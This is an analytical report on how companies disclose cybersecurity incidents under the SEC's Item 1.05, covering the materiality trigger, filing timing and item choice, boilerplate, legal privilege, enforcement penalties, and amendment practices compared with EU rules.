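The SEC's 2022 proposal would have required companies to judge materiality "as soon as reasonably practicable" after discovering an incident. Commenters objected that this would push companies to draw conclusions from too little information, and the SEC changed the wording to "without unreasonable delay". It also dropped several proposed disclosures, including whether the incident was continuing and whether the intruder had taken data.

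The SEC reasoned that a company would have done most of the work on its report by the time the deadline started. In judging an incident material, the company would usually have estimated its financial impact, so four business days would be enough to write it up. Knowing that an intruder has reached its "crown jewels", or has taken large quantities of particularly important data, may be enough for a company to judge an incident material before the full extent is clear.

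Other rules start the deadline earlier. The table compares three triggers.

| Trigger | Example | What starts the deadline | How an organisation could postpone the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | HIPAA, 60 days | Someone on the staff knows of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence | With difficulty, because deliberate ignorance does not help |
| Awareness | GDPR, 72 hours | The organisation is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data | By drawing out its initial checks |
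| Finding of materiality | SEC Item 1.05, four business days | The company concludes that a reasonable investor would consider the incident important | By putting off the conclusion, until the delay becomes unreasonable |

EDPB guidance lets an organisation that receives a warning investigate briefly before it counts as "aware" under the GDPR. The organisation only has to establish that a breach has probably happened, which is much easier than judging how much the breach matters. An organisation that loses an unencrypted memory stick becomes aware when it notices the loss, even if it never learns whether anyone read the files.

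Suppose a company gets an alert on a Monday and confirms on Tuesday that an intruder has opened customer files. Its GDPR report is due on Friday, when it may know little more than that. If the company also decides on Tuesday that the incident is material, its Item 1.05 filing is due the following Monday. If it decides this on Friday of the second week, the filing is due on Thursday of the third week, ten days later. By then the company may be able to give the number of customers affected and a rough cost, but investors will have traded its shares for those ten days without knowing about the breach.

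A disclosure deadline that starts after discovery need not delay warnings to other potential victims. The SEC said a company may alert similar companies and the government as soon as it discovers an incident, and that doing so does not in itself mean the company has judged the incident material.

The evidence of when a company decided whether an incident was material is mostly in its own records. Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, advised companies to train staff not to write down opinions or speculation about materiality, since opponents could later use such records against the company. A law-firm commentary on JD Supra, however, recommended that companies document their formal analysis. A company could do both by keeping only a final memo, which would show when the responsible managers decided but not when their colleagues first thought the incident was serious.

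The SEC has penalised a company for having no clear process. In December 2024, the bank Flagstar agreed to pay $3.5 million over its disclosures about a 2021 attack, without admitting or denying the findings. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Lessons Learned* (2025) quotes the SEC's finding that Flagstar had no guidance on which factors to consider in assessing materiality or on who was responsible for doing so.

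### How long companies took

Few companies disclose when they decided that an incident was material. The data vendor edgar.tools found the date in only 12 of 71 Item 1.05 filings. Nine of those 12 met the four-day deadline. For the other 59, outsiders cannot check whether the company filed on time or put off the decision.

The time between detection and filing is easier to measure, and it was short. Morrison (2024), in *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends*, summarises Debevoise & Plimpton's study of the first 11 companies to file. They filed an average of 5.45 business days after detecting the incident, and eight filed within four. By the end of 2024, 26 companies had filed. Debevoise & Plimpton found that these companies took an average of 7.88 business days and a median of 4.5, and that nearly half filed within four.

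These two averages imply that the 15 later companies took about 9.7 business days each. One case may account for much of the slowdown. AT&T learned of a theft in April 2024 and filed in July, after the Justice Department allowed it to wait. If Debevoise & Plimpton included that gap of about 57 business days, the other 14 companies averaged a little over six.

The SEC had predicted that an Item 1.05 filing would rarely be due within a week of discovery. But the median filing came 4.5 business days after discovery, not much longer than the GDPR's 72 hours, so many companies evidently didn't use the time the rule gave them. In practice, the deadline often worked as if it ran from when a company became aware of an incident rather than from when it judged the incident material.

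Some companies probably had little choice but to disclose. Of the 26 companies, 65% reported that the incident had disrupted their operations, and customers and employees tend to notice when systems go down. At fourteen of the companies, efforts to contain or repair the damage caused at least part of the disruption. Companies may also have had to notify other regulators or business partners, which would have made a leak more likely.

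Companies that filed so early had little time for the analysis that the SEC had assumed they would do first. After the rule's first 100 days, Debevoise & Plimpton (2024) observed that companies were disclosing incidents faster than they could analyse the financial impact. The law firm advised companies to be cautious about filing in the first stage of an investigation.

### Filing under Item 1.05 without a finding

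Many early filers did not say that their incidents were material. Goodwin, another law firm, reviewed the 17 companies that used Item 1.05 in its first five months. Nearly all wrote that they did not believe the incident had materially affected their finances or was likely to. Only one expected a material impact. Most also said that they were still investigating.

This is odd, because the item's title is "Material Cybersecurity Incidents" and its deadline starts when a company finds an incident material. Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* presumes that these companies filed out of an "abundance of caution". A company that files too early risks a letter from the SEC, while one that waits may later have to defend the delay to people who know how the incident turned out. The SEC had also told companies to resolve doubts in favour of investors and warned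 that doubts would be common.

A few companies filed under Item 8.01, the voluntary item for "other events", from the start. Hunton's *An Update on the SEC's Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* describes early filings of this kind that contained roughly the detail Item 1.05 requires. Presumably those companies had judged their incidents immaterial.

SEC staff began to question the practice in January 2024. V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, had written in its filing that it did not yet know the incident's full scope, nature and impact. The staff asked the company to amend the filing to describe all the material impacts, and mentioned relationships with suppliers and harm to reputation as possible examples. The company amended its filing less than two weeks later but, according to Debevoise & Plimpton, added no further material impacts.

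In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, a statement of 21 May 2024, the head of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance encouraged listed companies to keep some incidents out of Item 1.05 filings (Gerding, 2024). If a company had found an incident immaterial, or had not yet decided, it was encouraged to disclose it under a different item, such as Item 8.01. Gerding was concerned that investors would otherwise mistake immaterial incidents for material ones, and vice versa. A company that later found the incident material would still have to file under Item 1.05, and the voluntary filing did not excuse it from deciding without unreasonable delay.

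Gerding also said an incident may be so serious that a company can tell it is material before knowing its impact. He said the company should report such an incident under Item 1.05 and amend the filing once it knows the impact. Gerding stressed that he did not want to discourage voluntary disclosure. His statement had no legal force.

Between 24 May and 26 July, the staff sent 14 letters about Item 1.05 filings. In several, they asked why a company had used the item when it had reported no material impact. Hunton Andrews Kurth reports that some companies conceded they might have misread the rule. Others argued that whether an incident is material is a separate question from whether it has a material impact.

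Hackers took call and text records for nearly all of AT&T's customers. The company reported the theft under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K but said it had not determined whether the theft was reasonably likely to have a material impact on its finances. SEC staff rejected AT&T's position that an incident can be material without any material impact to disclose. But according to Hunton Andrews Kurth, several companies later made much the same argument and the staff did not object again.

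The retailer in the worked example shows why the argument is reasonable. A 10% chance of an $80 million loss could be material under Basic. But Item 1.05 requires firms to describe impacts that have occurred or are "reasonably likely", and a 10% chance may be too low for that. If so, the retailer would have to report a material incident with no material impact to describe. It could avoid this problem by describing the risk itself, including the records exposed and that it did not yet know whether the intruder had copied them.

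### The move to Item 8.01

Companies responded quickly to Gerding's statement. The table uses Debevoise & Plimpton's counts.

| Period | Companies using Item 1.05 | Of these, named a material impact at first | Companies using Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 to 21 May 2024 | 17 | 2 | 6 (from 1 January) |
| 21 May to 31 December 2024 | 9 | 5 | 28 |

After the statement, the share of Item 1.05 filers that named a material impact in their first filing rose from 12% to 56%. If the statement had made no difference, a rise at least this large would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

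After the statement, companies seem to have kept disclosing at about the same rate but changed the item they used. Before it, about 3.3 companies a month used Item 1.05 and 1.3 used Item 8.01, or 4.6 in all. Afterwards, the figures were 1.2 and 3.8. Three companies used both items in the later period, and if each is counted only once, the total was again about 4.6.

Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found a similar pattern. From April 2024 to early 2025, it counted 41 new disclosures, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. Six of the 15 reported a material impact on the company's finances, compared with none before April 2024.

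The law firms disagree on some details. For the months before the statement, Debevoise & Plimpton found two companies that reported a material impact, while Goodwin found one. Debevoise & Plimpton also found two companies that first reported a material impact in an amendment, while Greenberg Traurig found no amendment that confirmed one. The firms covered different periods and may have applied different definitions. A company can report a material impact on its operations but deny one on its finances, so a count limited to financial impact will be lower. There are so few filings that classifying one or two differently can change the conclusion.

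The counts for 2026 are harder to reconcile. ComplianceHub (2026) reports that Debevoise & Plimpton's May 2026 update listed 29 companies that had used Item 1.05 and 50 that had used Item 8.01, including five that had used both. This implies only three new Item 1.05 filers since the end of 2024. But edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures* lists 71 Item 1.05 incidents at 48 companies by mid-June 2026, and the vendor describes a steady two or three a month. That list may count some incidents more than once, but this would not explain the 19 extra companies. One of the lists must be incomplete or based on a different definition, so the ratio of 50 to 29 is weak evidence of how often companies find incidents material.

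All of these figures also omit incidents that companies describe only in their quarterly or annual reports. They also omit disclosures by foreign companies listed in the US, which use a different form, as SIFMA and the other trade groups note in their April 2026 letter.

### Caution or an unworkable threshold

The early filings have two plausible explanations. Companies may have understood that their incidents were probably immaterial and filed under Item 1.05 anyway, to be safe. Or they may have been unable to apply the materiality test within a few days and filed before they knew whether the incidents were material.

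The evidence that companies filed out of caution is fairly strong. The rule did not force them to file within days of detecting an incident, because they could have taken longer to decide whether it was material. Some admitted to the SEC that they might have misread the rule. When Gerding offered another item, companies moved to it without disclosing fewer incidents. Of the 19 companies that named no material impact in their first Item 1.05 filing, only two named one later. If the others had been waiting for the facts, more of them should eventually have reported a material impact.

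A low rate of confirmed harm is compatible with correct findings of materiality on the day of filing, which weakens that last point. If each of the 19 companies had faced a one-in-ten chance of serious harm when it filed, about two of them should have reported such harm later, and two did. The 10% figure is invented, so the match doesn't show that the companies applied Basic correctly.

Share prices also suggest that investors cared about these incidents. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures*, found that daily share prices fell on average around Item 1.05 filings from 2023 to 2025. edgar.tools reports that the share price fell in the five trading days after 41 of 61 filings, with a median change of −2.4%. If rises and falls were equally likely, 41 or more falls would happen less than 1% of the time. However, investors may have been reacting partly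 to the word "material" in the item's title. A better test would compare price changes after similar incidents that companies disclosed under the two items.

Other evidence suggests that the threshold is hard to apply quickly. Even after the statement, four of the nine companies that used Item 1.05 did not name a material impact at first. The three companies that started with Item 8.01 and later moved to Item 1.05 reached different conclusions. One found that a material impact on its results was reasonably likely, and later confirmed it. Another reported a material impact on its operations but not on its overall finances. The third denied any material financial impact and listed risks such as lawsuits and changes in customer behaviour, but did not explain which of them, if any, made the incident material.

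Companies probably chose Item 1.05 out of caution, because the materiality test was difficult to apply. The move to Item 8.01 does not show that they became better at judging materiality, because a company can use that item without deciding whether an incident is material. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide, reports that in 2026 Upbound Group disclosed incidents under Item 8.01 as "not material" on the facts it had, and promised to reassess them if the facts changed.

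The disadvantage of Item 8.01 for investors is that they may never learn whether the incident was material. A company that later decides it was must file again, but one that decides it was not has no duty to say so. In the 2026 count, at most five of the 50 companies that used Item 8.01 later reported the same incident under Item 1.05. Investors cannot tell whether the other 45 or more investigated properly and found nothing serious, or whether some of them never finished deciding.

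## Premature and boilerplate first reports

A company that files before deciding whether an incident is material often knows little about the incident. Its report can still help readers if it states the few facts the company has, but many early Item 1.05 filings surrounded those facts with boilerplate.

### First filings, sentence by sentence

UnitedHealth's filing of 21 February 2024, which PLI's *Form 8-K and Cybersecurity Events* (2024) reproduces, has nine sentences. In the two that are specific to this incident, the company reported that an intruder with suspected links to a nation state had entered some of Change Healthcare's systems, and that it believed its other systems were working. Two more direct readers to a web page with updates. The other five would fit almost any attack that takes systems offline. In those, the company said it had isolated the affected systems at once, was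 working to restore them but could not say how long this would take, and had hired leading experts. It added that some services might be unavailable and that it had not determined that a material financial impact was reasonably likely.

This filing was premature as well as generic, because one of its two specific sentences contained the attribution that the company later changed.

V.F. Corporation was just as general when it admitted that it did not yet know the scope, nature and impact of its incident, which Item 1.05 requires companies to disclose. The admission is honest, but readers can't tell from it what V.F. was trying to find out.

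Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed a much more specific report on 15 May 2025, four days after receiving an email from someone who claimed to have customer data and demanded money. According to the filing, reproduced on the website thrunt, the sender appeared to have paid support staff outside the United States to copy the data. Excluding the standard disclaimer at the end, about four of the filing's 16 sentences would fit any incident. Another reader might classify one or two sentences differently, but the gap between the two companies' reports is large.

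| | UnitedHealth, February 2024 | Coinbase, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got the access or data | Not stated | By paying support staff |
| Data taken | Not stated | Contact details, identity documents, account histories and other listed data |
| Number of people affected | Not stated | Not stated |
| Disruption | Change Healthcare's systems; duration unknown | No material disruption |
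| Estimated cost | None | $180 million to $400 million |
| Sentences that would fit almost any incident | 5 of 9 | 4 of 16 |

In the months before the email, Coinbase's security monitoring had caught staff looking at customer data without a business reason, and the company had dismissed them and warned customers. The email led it to conclude that these separate cases belonged to one campaign. UnitedHealth had at most a day to investigate. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what each company knew when it filed than of which was more candid.

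A short first report can still be specific. *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*, a data vendor's page, summarises a filing that the clothing company Levi Strauss made on 7 August 2026 under Item 8.01. According to the summary, an outsider used social engineering (tricking people rather than breaking software) to get into three employees' computers. A later report can confirm or correct both the method and the number.

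### What the surveys found

Law firms that read the early filings mostly describe them as thin. Hunton found that the first six filers wrote in general terms and followed the rule's wording "without much elaboration". All six added a disclaimer about forward-looking statements, although Form 8-K does not require one. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) similarly found after the first year that companies reported quickly but gave little more than the minimum.

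Greenberg Traurig saw companies give more detail after April 2024 about the affected systems and about whether the exposed data included sensitive personal information. But counts by Debevoise & Plimpton suggest that companies still provided much of the detail late. By the end of 2024, 20 companies had reported under Item 1.05 that an intruder had accessed or taken data. Six described the data in their first filing, nine did so only in an amendment, and the other five apparently never did.

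In an earlier survey covering the rule's first 100 days, Debevoise & Plimpton found that three of five such companies described the data in their first filings. The share then fell from 60% to 30%, the opposite of what Greenberg Traurig's account would suggest. Part of the fall may be due to the surveys' timing. An early filer that discovered a data theft months later would be in the second count but not the first, and it could not have described the theft in its initial report. The surveys cover too few companies to show whether first filings became more specific.

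Both surveys may also make the typical first report look better than it is. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) identifies cyber incidents from the text of filings and finds that, since the rule took effect, companies have disclosed about two thirds of them under items other than Item 1.05, mainly Item 8.01. Greenberg Traurig found those filings considerably shorter than Item 1.05 filings.

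The law firms give only their impressions of the filings' wording. Haapamäki and Sihvonen used a fixed method, but on annual reports rather than incident filings. They measured the length, redundancy and specificity of 3,440 descriptions of cyber risk management that US companies filed in 2024 under another part of the SEC's 2023 rules. Quality varied a good deal, partly with company size and financial performance. According to Aalto University, where Sihvonen works, it did not depend on whether the company had suffered earlier cyber incidents. If companies had been writing about their own circumstances, those that had been attacked should have had more to say.

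Share prices did not respond systematically to these annual descriptions, but they fell after incident filings. Block measured an average change of −3.07% across 54 Item 1.05 reports, from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49% on average, while shares in larger companies rose 0.43%. Block did not subtract general market movements, and counted repeat filings by the same company as separate incidents, though some were probably amendments. The study also did not compare specific filings with generic ones, so it cannot show whether investors reacted to the details or only to the news that an incident had occurred.

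### Missing facts, attackers and lawsuits

The simplest reason for a vague report is that the company does not yet know what happened. Debevoise & Plimpton note that a company may recognise very early that it could have lost data, yet take a long time to find every route by which the data could have left. This is consistent with the nine companies that described the data only in an amendment. It does not explain why a company would leave an open question out of its report, as UnitedHealth did when its first filing did not mention patient data, even to say that the company was checking.

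The SEC made such gaps harder to see when it dropped several proposed disclosures from the final rule. The proposal had set them out as a numbered list, which companies would have answered to the extent they knew (Debevoise, 2023), so readers could have seen which items a company skipped. The final rule requires companies to describe only the "material aspects" of the incident, so an omission can mean that the company doesn't know, considers the point immaterial, or prefers not to say.

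SEC staff later asked for some of this detail anyway. After AT&T reported the theft of its customers' call records, the staff asked what types of data were stolen, how many customers and which categories of customers were affected, how long the intrusion lasted and what methods the hackers used, according to Debevoise & Plimpton.

Companies also worry about helping the attacker. An intruder who is still inside a network can learn from a public report which compromised machines the company has found and which it has missed. Debevoise & Plimpton think the SEC's exception for details that would hamper a response could cover the suspected attacker's identity. The concern is reasonable when a report would reveal detection methods or unrepaired weaknesses, but much weaker when it would describe harm already done. A thief usually knows what was stolen and gains little from reading it in a filing,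 while customers may have no other way to find out.

Lawsuits give companies a more lasting reason to be vague. If a company writes that an intruder took 10,000 records and the final count is two million, shareholders can quote the first number in court. A statement that the company "continues to investigate" gives them much less evidence. Lawyers watch this risk closely, and PLI suggests that companies making voluntary disclosures consider Item 7.01 of Form 8-K instead of Item 8.01, because the SEC treats information under Item 7.01 as "furnished" and not "filed". Furnished information is exempt from one provision that lets investors sue over misleading filings, and it does not automatically become part of the documents a company uses to sell new securities.

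### Lawyers and the written record

Lawyers also influence what the company writes down during the investigation. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and other specialists between 2020 and 2022. They wanted to know how the wish to keep breach investigations out of court affects the investigations.

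In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyer. A related protection, work-product immunity, covers material prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit. Both can extend to a technical investigator hired by a lawyer to help with legal advice, so after a breach, an outside law firm often signs the contract with the investigators and supervises their work. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

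These protections are uncertain, so many lawyers try to prevent damaging documents from being written. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers blamed court decisions in 2020, including one involving the bank Capital One, which had made them less confident that they could keep such reports private. One said that about three quarters of their cases had produced a written report before the Capital One decision, and that at most a quarter did now.

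When investigators write a report, lawyers commonly help edit it. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs", which might simply make a report more factual, but a former investigator described spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers were also more willing to request a report when the client's security had been good. The best-documented incidents are therefore likely to be those in which the company has the least to hide.

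Most lawyers thought that investigators could pass on their recommendations orally. Investigators disagreed, saying that, as in a game of telephone, the lawyer passes on an incomplete or mistaken version. They also pointed out that staff leave, and that reading out 7,000 network addresses over the phone isn't useful.

Lawyers also restrict direct contact between the investigators and the client's staff, and those restrictions can start on the first day. The people who draft the initial report may have to rely on a lawyer's summary of the investigators' findings. A final written report usually comes too late to affect a filing made in the first week, but without one the company has less to check an amendment against months later. Schwarcz and colleagues did not study Item 1.05 filings, which began after their interviews, so this link between privilege and vague filings is an inference. They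 also caution that interviews can't establish how common a practice is across the industry.

### Public filings and confidential reports

Confidential reports to regulators should avoid some of these problems. Supporters expect companies to write more freely in them, which is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. Outside researchers could test this by comparing a company's public filing with its confidential report on the same incident, but they rarely have access to both.

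The interviews suggest that confidentiality alone may not be enough to get investigators' written findings to regulators. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often refuse to share these findings with regulators, law enforcement and insurers. Courts disagree about whether a company that shows a privileged document to a regulator can still withhold it from people who are suing it. One lawyer described writing a separate report to satisfy the GDPR or HIPAA, so that the investigators' privileged report could stay private.

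However, several lawyers would ask for a full report if a client faced demanding regulators and needed to show that it had responded well. Under CIRCIA, reporting an incident to the federal government also does not waive privilege. Once CIRCIA's reporting duty takes effect, CISA will be able to compare the confidential reports with public filings on the same incidents. If the reports to CISA contain answers to more questions and need fewer corrections, that would be good evidence that confidentiality improves reporting.

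Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping incident-response materials confidential whether or not a lawyer directed the work. In return, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write down what went wrong without creating a document for opposing lawyers, and companies could not use confidentiality to withhold the basic facts.

Making a report confidential also removes outside scrutiny, because customers, journalists and other victims cannot contradict a statement they never see. The developer may hold the only logs of an AI failure, so the regulator would need its own way to check the developer's account.

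### What Flagstar knew

The SEC has tried to counter vague disclosures with penalties. Its case against the bank Flagstar, which ended in December 2024, concerned an intrusion between 22 November and 25 December 2021. According to the SEC's order, as quoted by NYU Law, the intruder took personal information about roughly 1.5 million people on 3 and 4 December. Ransomware encrypted about 30% of the bank's workstations and servers, according to American Banker's *Flagstar to pay $3.5M for misleading about 2021 cyberattack*. Flagstar shut down its network for several hours and at times in December had trouble making, servicing and closing mortgage loans, according to the order as quoted by Dodd Frank Update.

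In its annual report of 1 March 2022, Flagstar warned that cyberattacks "may interrupt our business or compromise the sensitive data of our customers", although both had already happened. In a notice to customers on 17 June and a quarterly report on 9 August, the bank acknowledged unauthorised "access" to its network and customer data. The SEC (2024) found that Flagstar knew by then that the intruder had taken the data and disrupted several systems. The bank paid $3.55 million.

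Flagstar made the first of these statements about three months after the theft and the last about eight months after it, so a reporting deadline of a few days had little to do with them. A longer deadline would not have made them more accurate, because the bank already had the facts it left out.

The word "access" was accurate, since nobody can copy data without access to it, but a customer who reads that someone accessed a network may not realise that a criminal now has a copy of their personal details. Early reports often have good reason to use the word, because investigators have found evidence of entry but not of copying. It becomes misleading if the company keeps using it after investigators find evidence of copying.

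### The four settlements of October 2024

In October 2024, the SEC settled with four technology companies over their statements about the SolarWinds hack. Hackers, reportedly working for Russia, had hidden malicious code in Orion, SolarWinds' network management product, and used it to enter customers' systems. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* divides the cases into two types. Unisys and Check Point had described breaches as a general risk after learning that breaches had occurred. Avaya and Mimecast had disclosed their breaches but omitted details that the SEC considered material. *SEC fined 4 companies for misleading disclosures* (Paganini, 2024) lists the penalties.

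| Company | What it disclosed | What the SEC objected to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Hypothetical risk of a breach | Silence about actual intrusions; weak disclosure controls | $4 million |
| Check Point | Generic risk, much as before the breach | Silence about the actual intrusion | $995,000 |
| Avaya | A specific breach | Omissions, including the likely role of a nation state | $1 million |
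| Mimecast | A specific breach, in three Form 8-K filings | Omissions about stolen code and the number of exposed credentials | $990,000 |

Unisys had the most to disclose. According to Cooley PubCo (2024), the SEC alleged that the company found infected software in December 2020 and then received several warnings over the next 16 months that the intruder had taken over numerous accounts, some with administrator privileges, and transferred large amounts of data.

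The Republican commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented. Perkins Coie's *Dissenting Commissioners’ Statement in SEC Cyber Disclosure Enforcement Actions May Forecast Change* quotes their complaint that the SEC was conducting a "hindsight review" of the companies' disclosures. They thought many of the missing details would not have mattered to a reasonable investor. *More on “SEC Targets Cyber Disclosures”* (2024) reports their objection to the treatment of Avaya. The SEC had called Avaya's omission of a likely nation-state attacker material, but US agencies and the press had already named Russia as the likely culprit, so the dissenters doubted that the omission changed the total mix of information.

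The dissenters have the better argument about attribution, at least in a first report. A rule that penalises companies for not naming a suspected attacker will produce more wrong guesses like UnitedHealth's. Avaya's case was different because official attribution already existed, but a lawyer drafting a filing on day two may not make that distinction.

Their argument is much weaker for Unisys and Check Point. Those companies could have replaced a warning about what might happen with a sentence saying that it had happened, without needing to guess.

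### Warnings that fit any AI failure

AI companies also rely heavily on general warnings. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with the risk sections of SEC filings by the companies that provided or deployed the systems. They used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk, and a human coder largely agreed with the results in samples of 100. They had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

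In about 45% of these incidents, the company had already disclosed the relevant type of risk, but almost half of the valid matches between incidents and disclosures relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Only about 1% of incidents led the company to revise its disclosure to mention the particular product, technology or harm. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

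In November 2024, for instance, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues count this incident as covered because the annual reports of Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned that type of risk before and after the incident. The label does not mean that Alphabet described it to investors.

Unlike Unisys, most of these companies may have had no duty to tell investors about the incident. An incident can seriously harm one person without being material to a company of Alphabet's size. Filings covered the risk types behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security attacks, but only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to the news media. Anyone who hopes to learn about AI failures from securities filings will find mostly general warnings.

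### Do penalties make reports more truthful?

Penalizing companies for describing a known breach as hypothetical should make reports more truthful. A company can avoid the penalty by stating what it already knows, but not by using vaguer wording. Flagstar, Unisys and Check Point all paid penalties for statements that were too general.

Penalties for omitting details have a less certain effect. Mimecast filed three reports on its breach and paid $990,000, while Check Point kept its generic warning and paid $995,000. The cases differed in other ways, so the $5,000 gap does not measure the value of disclosure, but a lawyer comparing them would see little reward for telling investors more. A company facing such penalties might include every detail it can find, however trivial, or disclose as little as the rule allows and hope the incident never attracts attention.

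The SEC's 2011 guidance suggests how general warnings can multiply. Research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' cyber risk warnings were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after the guidance because companies began to include the warnings regardless of their exposure. These warnings appeared in annual risk descriptions, but lawyers could respond similarly to a penalty over a first report by adding a standard sentence to every filing.

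No one can yet measure how the 2024 penalties affected first reports. The more detailed filings that Greenberg Traurig identified date from April 2024 to early 2025, a period that began before the settlements and also included Gerding's statement and the SEC staff's letters. All five penalties concerned conduct before Item 1.05 took effect. The penalties are clearest as a warning to companies that already know the facts. On the first day, when a company knows very little, a vague report remains the safer choice. A company that limits what its investigators write down can also make it harder to prove what it later knew.

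### SEC enforcement after SolarWinds

The SEC has since dropped its best-known case in this area, a suit against SolarWinds and the company's chief information security officer over their statements about security. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* explains that a federal judge dismissed nearly all of the claims in July 2024, including those about the Form 8-K filings in which SolarWinds first disclosed the attack. The remaining claims concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds's website that described its passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped these in an agreement that Mondaq dates to 20 November 2025.

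The four companies settled in October 2024, three months after the judge's decision, so no court tested the SEC's case against them. The SEC's legal authority to penalise a sparse or mistaken early report is therefore less clear than it appears from the list of penalties. By February 2025, the SEC had not brought any case under Item 1.05 itself, according to Debevoise & Plimpton.

Republicans also gained a 2–1 majority on the SEC in January 2025, which put the two dissenters in control until a new chairman arrived. The SolarWinds case is over and the SEC is considering lighter disclosure rules, so a company filing in 2026 probably has less reason to fear a penalty for saying too little than one filing in late 2024 did. It can still face a private lawsuit over a specific statement that turns out to be wrong.

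## Amendments and staged reports

A vague first report does less harm if a fuller one soon replaces it. Under the SEC's Item 1.05, a company says which required facts it lacks and amends its filing when it finds them, but it has no fixed deadline for a complete account. EU rules instead have organisations report in stages. The GDPR lets an organisation add missing facts later, while NIS2 and DORA require further reports at set times, even if the organisation has learned little since the last one.

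### What each rule requires after the first report

| Rule | Next report | What it adds | Date for a full account | If the incident turns out not to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Amendment, within 4 business days of determining or obtaining a missing fact | The missing fact | None | No set procedure; companies amend to say they found no material impact |
| GDPR | Further phases, without undue further delay | Whatever was missing: nature of the breach, approximate numbers, likely consequences, response | None | The organisation updates the authority, which records that there was no breach |
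| NIS2 | 72 hours from awareness; an interim report if the authority asks | First assessment of severity and impact; technical traces of the attack, if available | One month after the 72-hour notification, with the likely root cause and remedies | No procedure in the directive |
| DORA | 72 hours after the first report, with updates as needed | Numbers of clients, counterparties and transactions affected | One month after the latest intermediate report, with root cause, remedies and costs | The firm reclassifies the incident, but only if it never met the thresholds |

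Item 1.05 requires a company to determine a missing fact without unreasonable delay, but a slow investigation can still postpone the amendment, much as a slow finding of materiality postpones the first filing. The SEC's 2022 proposal would have required companies to give updates in their quarterly and annual reports, so investors would at least have known when to look for them. In the final rule, the SEC replaced that requirement with the duty to amend.

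The main weakness of an amendment duty is that silence is ambiguous. Suppose a bank notices an intruder on 2 March and tells investors a few days later that it does not yet know whether customer data was taken. If it has not amended the filing by June, investors can't tell whether it is still looking, has given up, or has found something and is late in reporting it. Under DORA, the same bank would normally owe its supervisor a first report by 3 March, an intermediate report by 6 March and a final report by 6 April. The supervisor could then see if the final report was missing.

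Under DORA, however, a firm has a month from its latest updated intermediate report to file the final report, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), so it can keep postponing the final report by filing more updates. Under NIS2, if the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation files a progress report instead, then files the final report within a month of finishing its work on the incident.

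The rules also differ in how easily an organisation can withdraw a false alarm. In an example from EDPB guidance on the GDPR, an organisation reports a lost memory stick and later finds it misfiled on its premises. It tells the authority, which amends the record. Organisations face no penalty for reporting an incident that proves not to be a breach. Under DORA, which is stricter, a bank that contains a major incident within hours still owes a final report, because the incident met the thresholds for a while.

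### How US companies amended their filings

Amendments to Item 1.05 filings were common from the start. Two months after the rule took effect, the law firm Hunton counted three amended filings among the first six. The other three looked self-contained to the firm, though it noted that the companies might amend them later. By the end of March 2024, five of the first six companies on edgar.tools' list had amended their filings, though these may not be exactly the same six that Hunton counted.

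By early 2025, 13 of the 26 companies that had filed by the end of 2024 had amended their filings. The rate has since been lower. Of the 71 entries on edgar.tools' list in mid-June 2026, 22 were amendments, filed by 19 companies. Only six of those 19 first filed in 2025 or 2026, about a quarter of all the companies that first filed in those years. Some of the companies that had not amended had filed only weeks before and may have amended since. River Financial filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and then amended three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*.

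The list gives dates for both the original filing and the first amendment at 18 companies. Investors waited a median of about 27 days for the first amendment. First American Financial was the quickest, at seven days, while the drug distributor Cencora took 155 days and Wytec International 158. By comparison, an EU bank's supervisor should normally have the root cause of an incident in about five weeks.

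Amendments can also lag behind a company's other public statements. UnitedHealth publicly named ALPHV as the attacker about a week after its first filing, but did not amend the filing until 8 March, about a week after that.

Greenberg Traurig found that companies mostly used amendments to report that operations had resumed and that they had found no material impact. Companies also used amendments to disclose thefts of data. A company can correctly report both a theft of customer records and no material impact, because the theft may not affect its finances much. edgar.tools uses AI to label each filing by type of incident. At five of the 18 companies, the label changed from "unauthorized access" in the original filing to "data breach" in the first amendment, and at none did it change the other way. The labels are rough, but the pattern fits Debevoise & Plimpton's finding that nine companies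 described the affected data only in an amendment.

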